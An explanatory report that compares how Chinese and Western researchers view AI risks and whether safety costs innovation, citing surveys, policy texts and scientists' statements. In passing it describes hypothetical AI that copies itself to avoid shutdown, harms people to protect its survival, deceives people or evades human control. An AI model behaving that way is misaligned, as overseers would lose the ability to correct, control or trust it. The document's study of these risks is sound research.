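# AI safety concerns among Chinese and Western researchers, and whether innovation and safety conflict in each setting

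## Who is being compared, and what a conflict between innovation and safety would mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, deliberate abuse or loss of human control. The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scientists in both countries warn about its dangers, and they do so under different governments and commercial pressures. There is disagreement over whether Chinese and Western researchers fear the same things, and over whether precautions hinder innovation, as many politicians and executives assume, or help it, as often stated in Chinese policy language.

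The Western side of the comparison is mainly the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Opinion varies widely within each setting, and some people work across both. Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, spent thirty years at American universities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, as a contributor alongside researchers from Berkeley, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment in Washington.

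### The researchers and the bodies around them

In China, the best-known people speaking about severe AI risk are professors. Yao and Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. The central figures among policy scholars are Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet), and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, both at Tsinghua. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how this group won official backing for CnAISDA, the network that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes.

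Professors matter more in China's AI safety debate than in Washington's. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate the American discussion. Sheehan also found that American companies published a good deal of safety research and Chinese companies relatively little. The Western field also includes university groups, independent non-profits and government testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

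A handful of Chinese institutions come up repeatedly. Most descriptions of them here come from *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes.

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops models with money from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology; the Peking University professor Huang Tiejun chairs it.
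- Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed, does AI research and much of China's safety testing under its director, Zhou Bowen.
- CAICT, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and runs the main industry alliance.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's voluntary AI risk framework and technical guidance for testing what generative models produce.
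- The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, which Xue leads, does policy research and hosts foreign experts.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both the chief internet censor and an AI regulator, and companies need its review before they offer a generative model to the public.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, and security, meaning protection against hostile acts. For years Communist Party leaders said that China must ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. If *anquan* is translated as "safe", the statement could come from a Western safety researcher who wants AI not to cause accidents and people to be able to stop it. Translating it as "secure" makes the statement about sovereignty, with AI that withstands attack and that China controls without depending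 on foreigners. Sheehan concluded from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control.

Context does not always make the meaning of *anquan* so clear. In July 2024 a major party document called for oversight of AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "safety". Sheehan noticed that the clause appears in a passage on public emergencies, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. This placement suggests that the clause concerns large-scale danger. Yet the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and left out the extreme risks that Western researchers usually mean by "AI safety". Translators also render the word differently. DigiChina translated one CAICT report as *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), and ChinAI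 translated a later one as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

### Four things people worry about

Much of what Chinese regulators have done in the name of *anquan* is content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of a model's output. The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese media, examined a set of standards in force since November 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The group also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend cultural exchange programmes for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's preservation work. Content security also covers material that isn't political.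 The translator's note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* lists pornography, bullying and hate speech as targets alongside criticism of the party's monopoly on power. Western companies also filter much of this non-political material.

Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) singles out cyberattacks and biology, where the fear is that a small group could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A company could pass every content security test about Taiwan and still sell a model that helps such a group.

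Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, for instance one that copies itself to other computers to avoid being switched off. American and Chinese experts in a long-running unofficial dialogue wrote parallel glossaries, which allow an unusually direct comparison of how the two sides define the term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines it as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee a system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) has a similar clause about oversight, but also counts any system that fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, which, read literally, includes an ordinary malfunction. The Chinese entry also includes terrorists acquiring knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through AI, which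 most Western researchers would call misuse. So a Chinese and an American expert who both say they worry about loss of control may mean somewhat different events.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control also matters for priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported on a state-affiliated think tank that accepted loss of control as a real risk from very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring, listed in *AI Safety in China*, showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

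Existential risk is defined by the severity of the possible outcome, which is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Either misuse or loss of control could cause such an outcome. In a 2024 interview quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng said that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". Definitions vary. The Brookings glossary defines the threshold as permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population, or the loss of half of global infrastructure or livable environment, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still take existential risk in that sense seriously.

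### Three ways safety could cost something

"Innovation versus safety" can refer to at least three different conflicts. One is a technical trade-off, which exists if making a model safer makes it less capable or more expensive to build. Zhang Bo thinks this trade-off exists in principle, and has said that machines cannot become intelligent while completely obeying human control, since they need some freedom and initiative. Huang Tiejun disagrees, or at least frames the issue differently. Asked whether capability and safety conflict, Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" is literally "spear-shield".) This answer leaves open who would pay for the added protection. Both remarks appear in Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

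Innovation and safety conflict commercially when safety work delays a release, loses revenue or helps a rival. In a note to CSET's translation of the final version of China's generative AI standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the translator doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

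A national trade-off arises when safety rules slow one country's AI sector relative to others. US Vice President JD Vance alluded to this in Paris in February 2025 when he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Sheehan records a similar saying among Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

An invented example shows how differently safety testing can affect a model's capability, the company that built it and the country's AI sector. A company has finished a model that scores 80 out of 100 on a coding test and should earn $20 million a month. It holds the model back for three months of safety testing, which costs $5 million. The testers discover that the model will write attack software on request. The engineers fix this, and the model still scores 80, so it has lost no capability. The delay and testing cost the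 company $65 million, including $60 million in lost sales. A domestic rival picks up $45 million of those sales and a foreign rival picks up the other $15 million, so the country's AI sector loses $15 million in sales, a quarter of what the company lost.

If a law imposed the same three-month delay on every domestic company, the domestic rival could not step in, and the sector would lose $60 million if the foreign supplier took all the business. The national loss would be four times as large as before. A technical loss can also occur without a commercial one, as it would have if the engineers had used a quick filter that cut the score to 77 without any customer noticing.

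Testing may even pay for itself. Suppose the untested model had a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost the company $800 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and testing reduced that chance to 1 percent. The expected saving would be $72 million, leaving the company $7 million ahead after the cost of testing. If testing reduced the chance by less than about eight percentage points, the company would lose money. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well for real frontier models. The company's calculation would also leave out much of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, because that damage would fall on people who were never customers.

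### Security as a condition of development

Chinese leaders make a similar argument about the whole country. Xi Jinping introduced the slogan "integrate development and security" in 2014, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. In March 2023 he called security "the bedrock of development", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses better coordinating development, security* (2023). The party's Central Committee repeated the idea in October 2025, saying that security is the prerequisite for development and that development guarantees security. China Daily's *Plan to ensure both development and security* (2025) presents this as a principle for the entire 2026–30 plan. On this view there is no trade-off between the two, because a country that neglects security will not develop for long.

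However, the doctrine concerns national security at large, including social stability, and has no particular bearing on whether a laboratory should test a model for three months. It also coexists with the saying about failing to develop, so an official can find authority for either tightening or loosening the rules. Testing the claim for AI requires a mechanism. Singer and colleagues suggest one: after a major accident, Chinese leaders could quickly turn from promoting innovation to managing risk, and companies would then face the consequences of having been careless. Elmgren and Guest point to a commercial incentive, since companies probably enter CAICT's safety tests in large part because a good score helps them sell their products.

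### What counts as evidence

Opinions are easier to collect than other evidence, but they are a less reliable guide to what people do. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but according to Logogram, his institute, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research.

Signing a statement commits the signer a little more, depending on the text. China took on no new requirements when it signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, and Sheehan notes that it had another reason to sign, which was to keep its seat in international talks.

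Published tests are better, if one checks what they measure. BAAI's evaluation platform has a "safety and values" category that covers both help with cyberattacks and content "harmful to the national image". CAICT's benchmark began in April 2024 with items such as a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI found that the early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

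Spending and rule changes are harder to fake, because money spent on safety cannot also go to a larger model, and a rule binds companies that would rather ignore it. The motive can still be unclear. One Chinese testing document encouraged developers to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but a later draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted them. Elmgren and Guest record the omission, but it does not show whether companies objected, officials thought the risks remote, or nobody knew how to test for them.

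Public statements from China need particular care because the party has extensive control over university staffing and research priorities. Prominent people generally avoid contradicting its line, and sometimes they repeat a message on instruction. Logogram argues that experts still have considerable leeway on questions the leadership hasn't settled, and that their warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners because most are made in Chinese to Chinese audiences. That seems right, though the warnings are better evidence of what the experts think than of government policy. Wording can also depend on the audience. For example, CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

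Western researchers can criticise their governments far more freely than Chinese researchers can, but many work for companies that sell AI or depend on grants from people with firm views about it. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models casts the big technology companies as "essential partners in control". It is fair to suspect self-interest here, though a motive for making a claim does not make it false. The same suspicion applies in China, where Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

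The selection of evidence is another problem. MIRI, which collected Zeng's remark about ants, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a strong reason to look for Chinese scientists who sound alarmed. Scholars who explain China to English readers also have funding ties. CSET, whose translations of the generative AI standard appear above, was founded with money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background in 2026. The translations may be perfectly accurate, but the same funder can support several sources that appear to be separate.

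## What surveys of AI researchers show

If enough researchers reply, a survey is a better guide to the profession's views than public warnings are, because it also reaches people who haven't chosen to issue one. The fullest evidence about China dates from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Large international surveys since then have included Chinese researchers but have mostly combined their answers with those from other countries.

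### Dangerous, but worth developing

Zeng Yi, who has warned publicly about superintelligence, ran the 2021 survey with Kang Sun, a research fellow at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded. Their 2023 paper, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, reports 1,032 valid replies to a 13-item questionnaire that they posted openly and shared on the messaging app WeChat. About 29 percent of the respondents worked in AI, half as scholars and half in technical development. The largest group, 38 percent, came from professions outside science and scholarship. The overall figures therefore describe interested members of the Chinese public better than they describe AI researchers.

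Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both AI that matches humans in every respect and superintelligence, which surpasses them. Some 68 percent of respondents thought strong AI posed an existential risk to humans, and 77 percent thought people should develop it. BAAI and three Chinese professional societies also helped invite 63 experts with fellowships or similar honours. Among them, the figures were 72 and 79 percent.

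The survey provides only weak evidence that China's leading experts worry more than other respondents. Respondents could skip questions, and the experts' percentages correspond to 44 of 61 answers on risk and 49 of 62 on development. Their lead over the whole sample is equivalent to two or three people on risk and one person on development. Across the full sample, people outside AI were more likely than people in the field to see an existential risk.

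Of the 63 experts, 44 saw an existential risk and 49 favoured development, so at least 30 held both views. In the whole sample, at least about 45 percent held both views, if nearly everyone answered both questions.

A respondent could consistently see a risk in strong AI and still favour developing it. The question was whether strong AI poses a risk, with no mention of how large, so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent could answer yes, as could someone who put it at 60 percent. Most respondents also thought the technology was a long way off. The most popular date for its arrival was 2050, and the second most popular was after 2120, which would leave decades for work on control. About 69 percent believed that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. The experts in favour of development expected major benefits, including higher productivity, help in preventing natural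 disasters and an expansion of human intelligence. Someone who expects these benefits and thinks the danger is preventable has good reason to want both development and precautions.

(Summaries of the survey, including one by Zeng and Sun themselves, can give the impression that 90 percent expected strong AI only after 2120. The detailed results show that 89 percent is the share who chose any date at all.)

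The written answers are some evidence that respondents meant it when they agreed to "existential risk", which is easy to do on a phone questionnaire. When they described the risks in their own words, they wrote most often about AI that people cannot control. Some of the honoured experts mentioned AI competing with humans for resources and people being unable to constrain it. That is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control, and these respondents wrote it before the subject became fashionable.

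International surveys have also found the combination of hope and fear that Zeng and Sun found, so it is not distinctively Chinese. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 percent thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task would more likely turn out well than badly, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

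### Estimates of extinction by region

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and it had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19 percent. The wording evidently affected the answers, because the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the general one that includes it. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5 percent.

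The paper's appendix groups respondents by where they took their first degree. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10 percent among those who studied in Asia and 5 percent among those who studied in North America or Europe, which is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is a Western preoccupation. Those who studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

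However, this comparison differs greatly from one between China and the West. "Asia" includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries. A Peking University graduate who now works in California counts as Asian, and the appendix does not separate people by where they work. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10.

Another result in the same appendix suggests more optimism among researchers educated in Asia. Respondents divided 100 percentage points between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Those with Asian and North American degrees both gave a median of 5 percent to the extremely bad outcome. The Asian group gave more to the extremely good outcome (15 percent, compared with 10 percent) and less to moderately bad ones. These figures give no reason to think that researchers educated in Asia dismiss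 extinction more readily than others do, but they support little beyond that.

The survey has drawn other criticism. Only 15 percent of the people it reached took part, despite an offer of $50. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that this treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Coefficient Giving funded the survey, so the caution about shared funders also applies.

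Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Self-selection can also have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard chose a range of 40 to 60 percent on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5 percent. These effects are a good reason to distrust the absolute numbers. They matter less for the regional comparison, because everyone received the same invitation, unless people in different regions had different reasons for accepting it.

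More recent interviews suggest that views also differ within the West, which a comparison of China with the West as a whole would miss. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on conversations with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce ever better systems. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought this was impossible or years away. British and German participants expressed similar doubts, and one student contrasted them with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". This evidence is limited, since the sample was small and the professor was describing other people's opinions.

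Researchers' views of AI risk could depend more on how advanced their laboratory's models are than on their nationality. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that engineers at some leading Chinese laboratories said an existential threat seemed distant, partly because their models still trailed American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. If that is the reason, the difference in concern should shrink as Chinese models catch up.

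### Main worries and the influence of companies

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed about 99,500 authors of AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable replies. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent, misinformation at 8.8 percent and the effect on jobs at 7.1 percent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

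O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in policy and the media. Few researchers put extinction first, but the others may still think it possible. Someone who gives it a 5 percent chance may reasonably worry more about false information that is already spreading. The result also depends on how finely one sorts the answers. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk they make up as much as 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use, though the true total is probably a little lower because an answer could fall into several categories.

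The same respondents were uneasy about the role of business in AI. A majority agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Two thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. In the written answers, 3.2 percent worried most that AI serves private profit instead of the public, almost as many as named existential risk. Another 3.9 percent named the concentration of power, and 2.1 percent criticised the conduct of big technology companies. One respondent complained that AI's owners are "only interested in money and power".

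These answers suggest that many researchers see a conflict between commercial aims and the public interest, but they are only indirect evidence of a trade-off between those aims and safety. Researchers who think that industry has too much influence may fear that companies will release dangerous models, or they may resent that universities can't afford the computers. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, which compete with companies for staff and attention. Those in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI.

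Twenty-five percent of respondents worked in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom, 29 percent in the European Union and 8 percent in China. The questionnaire was available only in English. The UCL team found that UK-based researchers did not differ markedly from the rest, but it published no such comparison for China. None of the 13 main findings listed for the companion report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), compares countries.

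A breakdown by country would be useful for some questions. Chinese researchers make up eight percent of the sample, or between 300 and 340 people, depending on whether one counts respondents who didn't give their country. That is enough to estimate their opinion of industry's role to within five or six percentage points, leaving aside bias in who replied. The group would be far too small for studying those whose main worry is existential risk, because at the worldwide rate only about 11 of them would have named it.

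The closest evidence in this research on the commercial motives of Chinese companies is a remark by the professor in the 2025 interviews. The professor called the companies "very application oriented" and said they wanted to use AI to make money, meaning that they were not dreaming of taking over the world. This could be reassuring, since a company selling practical tools may have little interest in building a superintelligence. It could equally mean that such a company has little reason to pay for research into loss of control.

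### Faster or slower development

Surveys have asked how fast AI should advance more often than whether safety hinders its progress. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. The table below includes these students, but they belong in a separate category because they are people who may become researchers. The publication Cybernews conducted the newest survey from 1 to 9 October 2026, questioning 103 people who had written AI and machine-learning papers. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the details.

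| Source and date of answers | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | Which speed of global AI progress would make you most optimistic for humanity? | 35% slower, 27% current, 38% faster |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at two Beijing universities | Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI? | 35% yes, 43% no |
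| Tech Brew (2025) on the UCL survey, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | 29% yes, about 40% no |
| Playtech on the Cybernews survey, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Should development of the most advanced AI slow down? | Nearly 40% yes |

The questions in the table differ too much to establish that researchers have gradually become more cautious. "As quickly as possible" is an extreme position, and a person can reject it while being content with the present speed. A temporary worldwide pause is also much more drastic than somewhat slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is probably the Cybernews survey. If so, the two figures are compatible,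 since the higher one includes people who want development to stop.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a better indication of whether researchers think safety and progress conflict. In it, 70 percent wanted society to give research on reducing the risks of AI more priority than it had at the time, and about 65 percent preferred the current speed of progress or a faster one. If those figures hold for the whole group, at least a third wanted more safety research but not slower progress. These people presumably think it is possible to have both, though nobody asked them directly.

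Another survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, came closer to offering a choice between safety and innovation. It covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Some 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans across most tasks. The remaining 23 percent put AGI first. The result shows which aim respondents would choose if the two competed, but not whether the aims do compete.

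Eighty percent of the Beijing students expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese poll by Zeng's centre in which about a third of respondents supported some form of six-month pause, while 91 percent supported a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. Many of these respondents apparently thought regulation was compatible with development, or at least preferred it to stopping.

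Only 17 percent of the students worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent did not, and they ranked it below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a possible cause of extinction. But when Corvino and Li asked them to rank the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. For a rough Western comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent of whom agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. That question was about priorities, so the 17 and 40 percent figures don't measure the gap between the two groups of students.

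Nearly all of these results are dated. In 2023, the combined forecast of Grace's respondents was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. By October 2026, according to Playtech, 22 percent of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The definitions differ, and the Cybernews sample was small, at 103 people, but opinions from before 2025 should be treated as historical rather than current. AI Impacts, the Berkeley project behind the 2023 survey, surveyed 1,580 more researchers in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

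AI researchers still express both hope and fear, although their forecasts have changed. In the Cybernews survey, 64 percent of the 103 respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, so at least 12 respondents must have held both opinions.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

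A survey published in 2021 did find a clear difference linked to China in how researchers viewed competition between the United States and China. It asked 524 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate the importance of problems in governing AI, on a scale with a maximum of 3. Those who took their first degree in China rated managing this competition 2.26 on average, while those who took theirs in Europe rated it 1.59.

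The gap is large for such a short scale, perhaps because the rivalry affects Chinese graduates personally, through visas, restrictions on technology and suspicion of joint research, while Europeans can more easily see it as a dispute between other countries. The ratings don't show what respondents wanted done about the rivalry. A high rating could reflect fear that safety rules will let the other country get ahead, which is the national trade-off, or fear that the race will lead both countries to neglect safety.

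Hardly anyone mentions the rivalry unprompted. In the UCL survey, 0.2 percent of the written answers (about seven people out of 3,718) named geopolitics as the main worry. This doesn't contradict the 2021 study, because many researchers can consider a problem important even if almost none consider it their main worry, and the UCL sample included relatively few people working in China.

Among the Beijing students, 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 percent agreed. Corvino and Li warn that this question and the one on regulation were political, and that the majority answers matched the government's preferences. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so they may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. But Corvino and Li point out that large majorities of Americans also favour regulation,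 which makes the Chinese support for it easier to take at face value. American opinion on cooperating with China is more mixed, so the comparison gives no similar reason to trust the students' answers about cooperation.

### The comparison that no survey has made

No survey has asked comparable groups of researchers, in both Chinese and English, whether safety and innovation conflict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk, but among those who gave a region, 91 came from North America, 76 from Europe and only 17 from all of Asia. Yicai Global's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research* reports on a survey that does separate out Chinese respondents, but it asked scientists of all kinds about the AI tools they use. In that survey, 68 percent of Chinese respondents and 29 percent of American ones thought that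 AI tools gave them more choices. These answers are little evidence of how AI researchers view safety.

A good bilingual survey would have to describe dangers in plain terms, because even experts don't share a vocabulary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Translation adds to the problem. Corvino and Li could not find a literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI" and used "frontier AI" instead. A question about *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", would be even more ambiguous. It would be safer to ask about a specific event, such as a model helping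 someone make a biological weapon.

The survey would also need to ask separately about the three kinds of trade-off: whether the precautions researchers know of make models less capable, whether they have seen safety work delay a release, and whether they think stricter rules would put their country behind. The organisers would have to record where each person studied and now works, and compare people in similar jobs, because a Chinese professor and an American company engineer differ in job as well as nationality.

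A survey needs about 385 respondents in each country to detect a difference between 40 percent agreement in one and 50 percent in the other, by the usual statistical standards. The UCL team obtained one usable reply for every 23 invitations, and at that rate about 9,000 invitations per country would be enough. Getting honest answers would be harder than getting enough replies, especially in China on the question about falling behind, and the organisers would need a way to pay respondents without asking for their WeChat IDs.

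## Warnings and joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Surveys record only short answers to fixed questions. Speeches, interviews and joint declarations come from far fewer people, but they show in more detail what those people fear and what they would give up to prevent it.

### Two comparisons of public texts

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements about extreme AI risks by technical and policy leaders in China and the United States. They began their Chinese search with the usual term for artificial general intelligence and added other terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment", which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. They favoured statements by officials, senior academics and government advisers. Their American search was similar and focused on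 policymakers and people testifying to Congress.

Chinese and Western experts both described AI systems that escape human control, and some on each side linked this risk to self-preservation. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In 2023, Bengio told a US Senate committee that people could lose control of an AI system whose goal implies its own survival. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. The clearest difference was that the Chinese material also covered content security.

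Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection leaves out scientists who dismiss those risks. It shows that some senior people in both countries are worried, but not how common the worry is. Their impression, not based on a count, is that the Chinese scholars who voice existential concerns are an "influential minority". This impression seems to conflict with Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, in which most of the honoured experts saw an existential risk. Both could be right, because answering a questionnaire takes less commitment than making a speech, especially where public statements can have political consequences.

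Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared government and company publications. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their differences by discussion.

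Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality. Both sides wanted AI systems to work reliably and users to know what they were dealing with. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, explainability, dangerous capabilities and robustness (whether a system still works in unusual conditions), and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less on policy, with weak overlap on risk assessments, liability and the disclosure of information.

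Chinese and American documents agreed moderately on dangerous capabilities but differed on what to test. CAICT's safety benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as a content security issue, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already do with the internet. A model that recites facts from a school chemistry book might fail a strict content test without giving an attacker anything new. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that American documents discussed persuasion, self-replication and evading human control much more than Chinese ones did.

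Their American evidence is now dated, because 161 of its 189 passages came from executive-branch documents, particularly Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, and so has an interest in finding common ground. Even so, the two studies suggest that in 2024 the scientists who spoke publicly about loss of control had more in common than their countries' official and corporate documents did.

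### Five Chinese scientists and their Western counterparts

Andrew Yao's position is close to Bengio's. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and both have warned about AI that deceives people. MIRI quotes Yao's prediction from June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training a model as well as before deploying it. Yao spoke more generally of working together as a global community.

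Zeng Yi openly accepts that safety may slow AI development. In an interview published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng said that developers should not lower safety guardrails to preserve a model's capabilities, and that slowing down a little was better than risking irreversible harm. The nearest Western figure is probably Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who is president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute organised a 2023 open letter, which Zeng signed, calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Zeng has a more unusual long-term solution, which is for superintelligence to develop empathy and altruism on its own, because Zeng doubts that values imposed from outside will hold. People who fear machines with independent goals may find this equally worrying.

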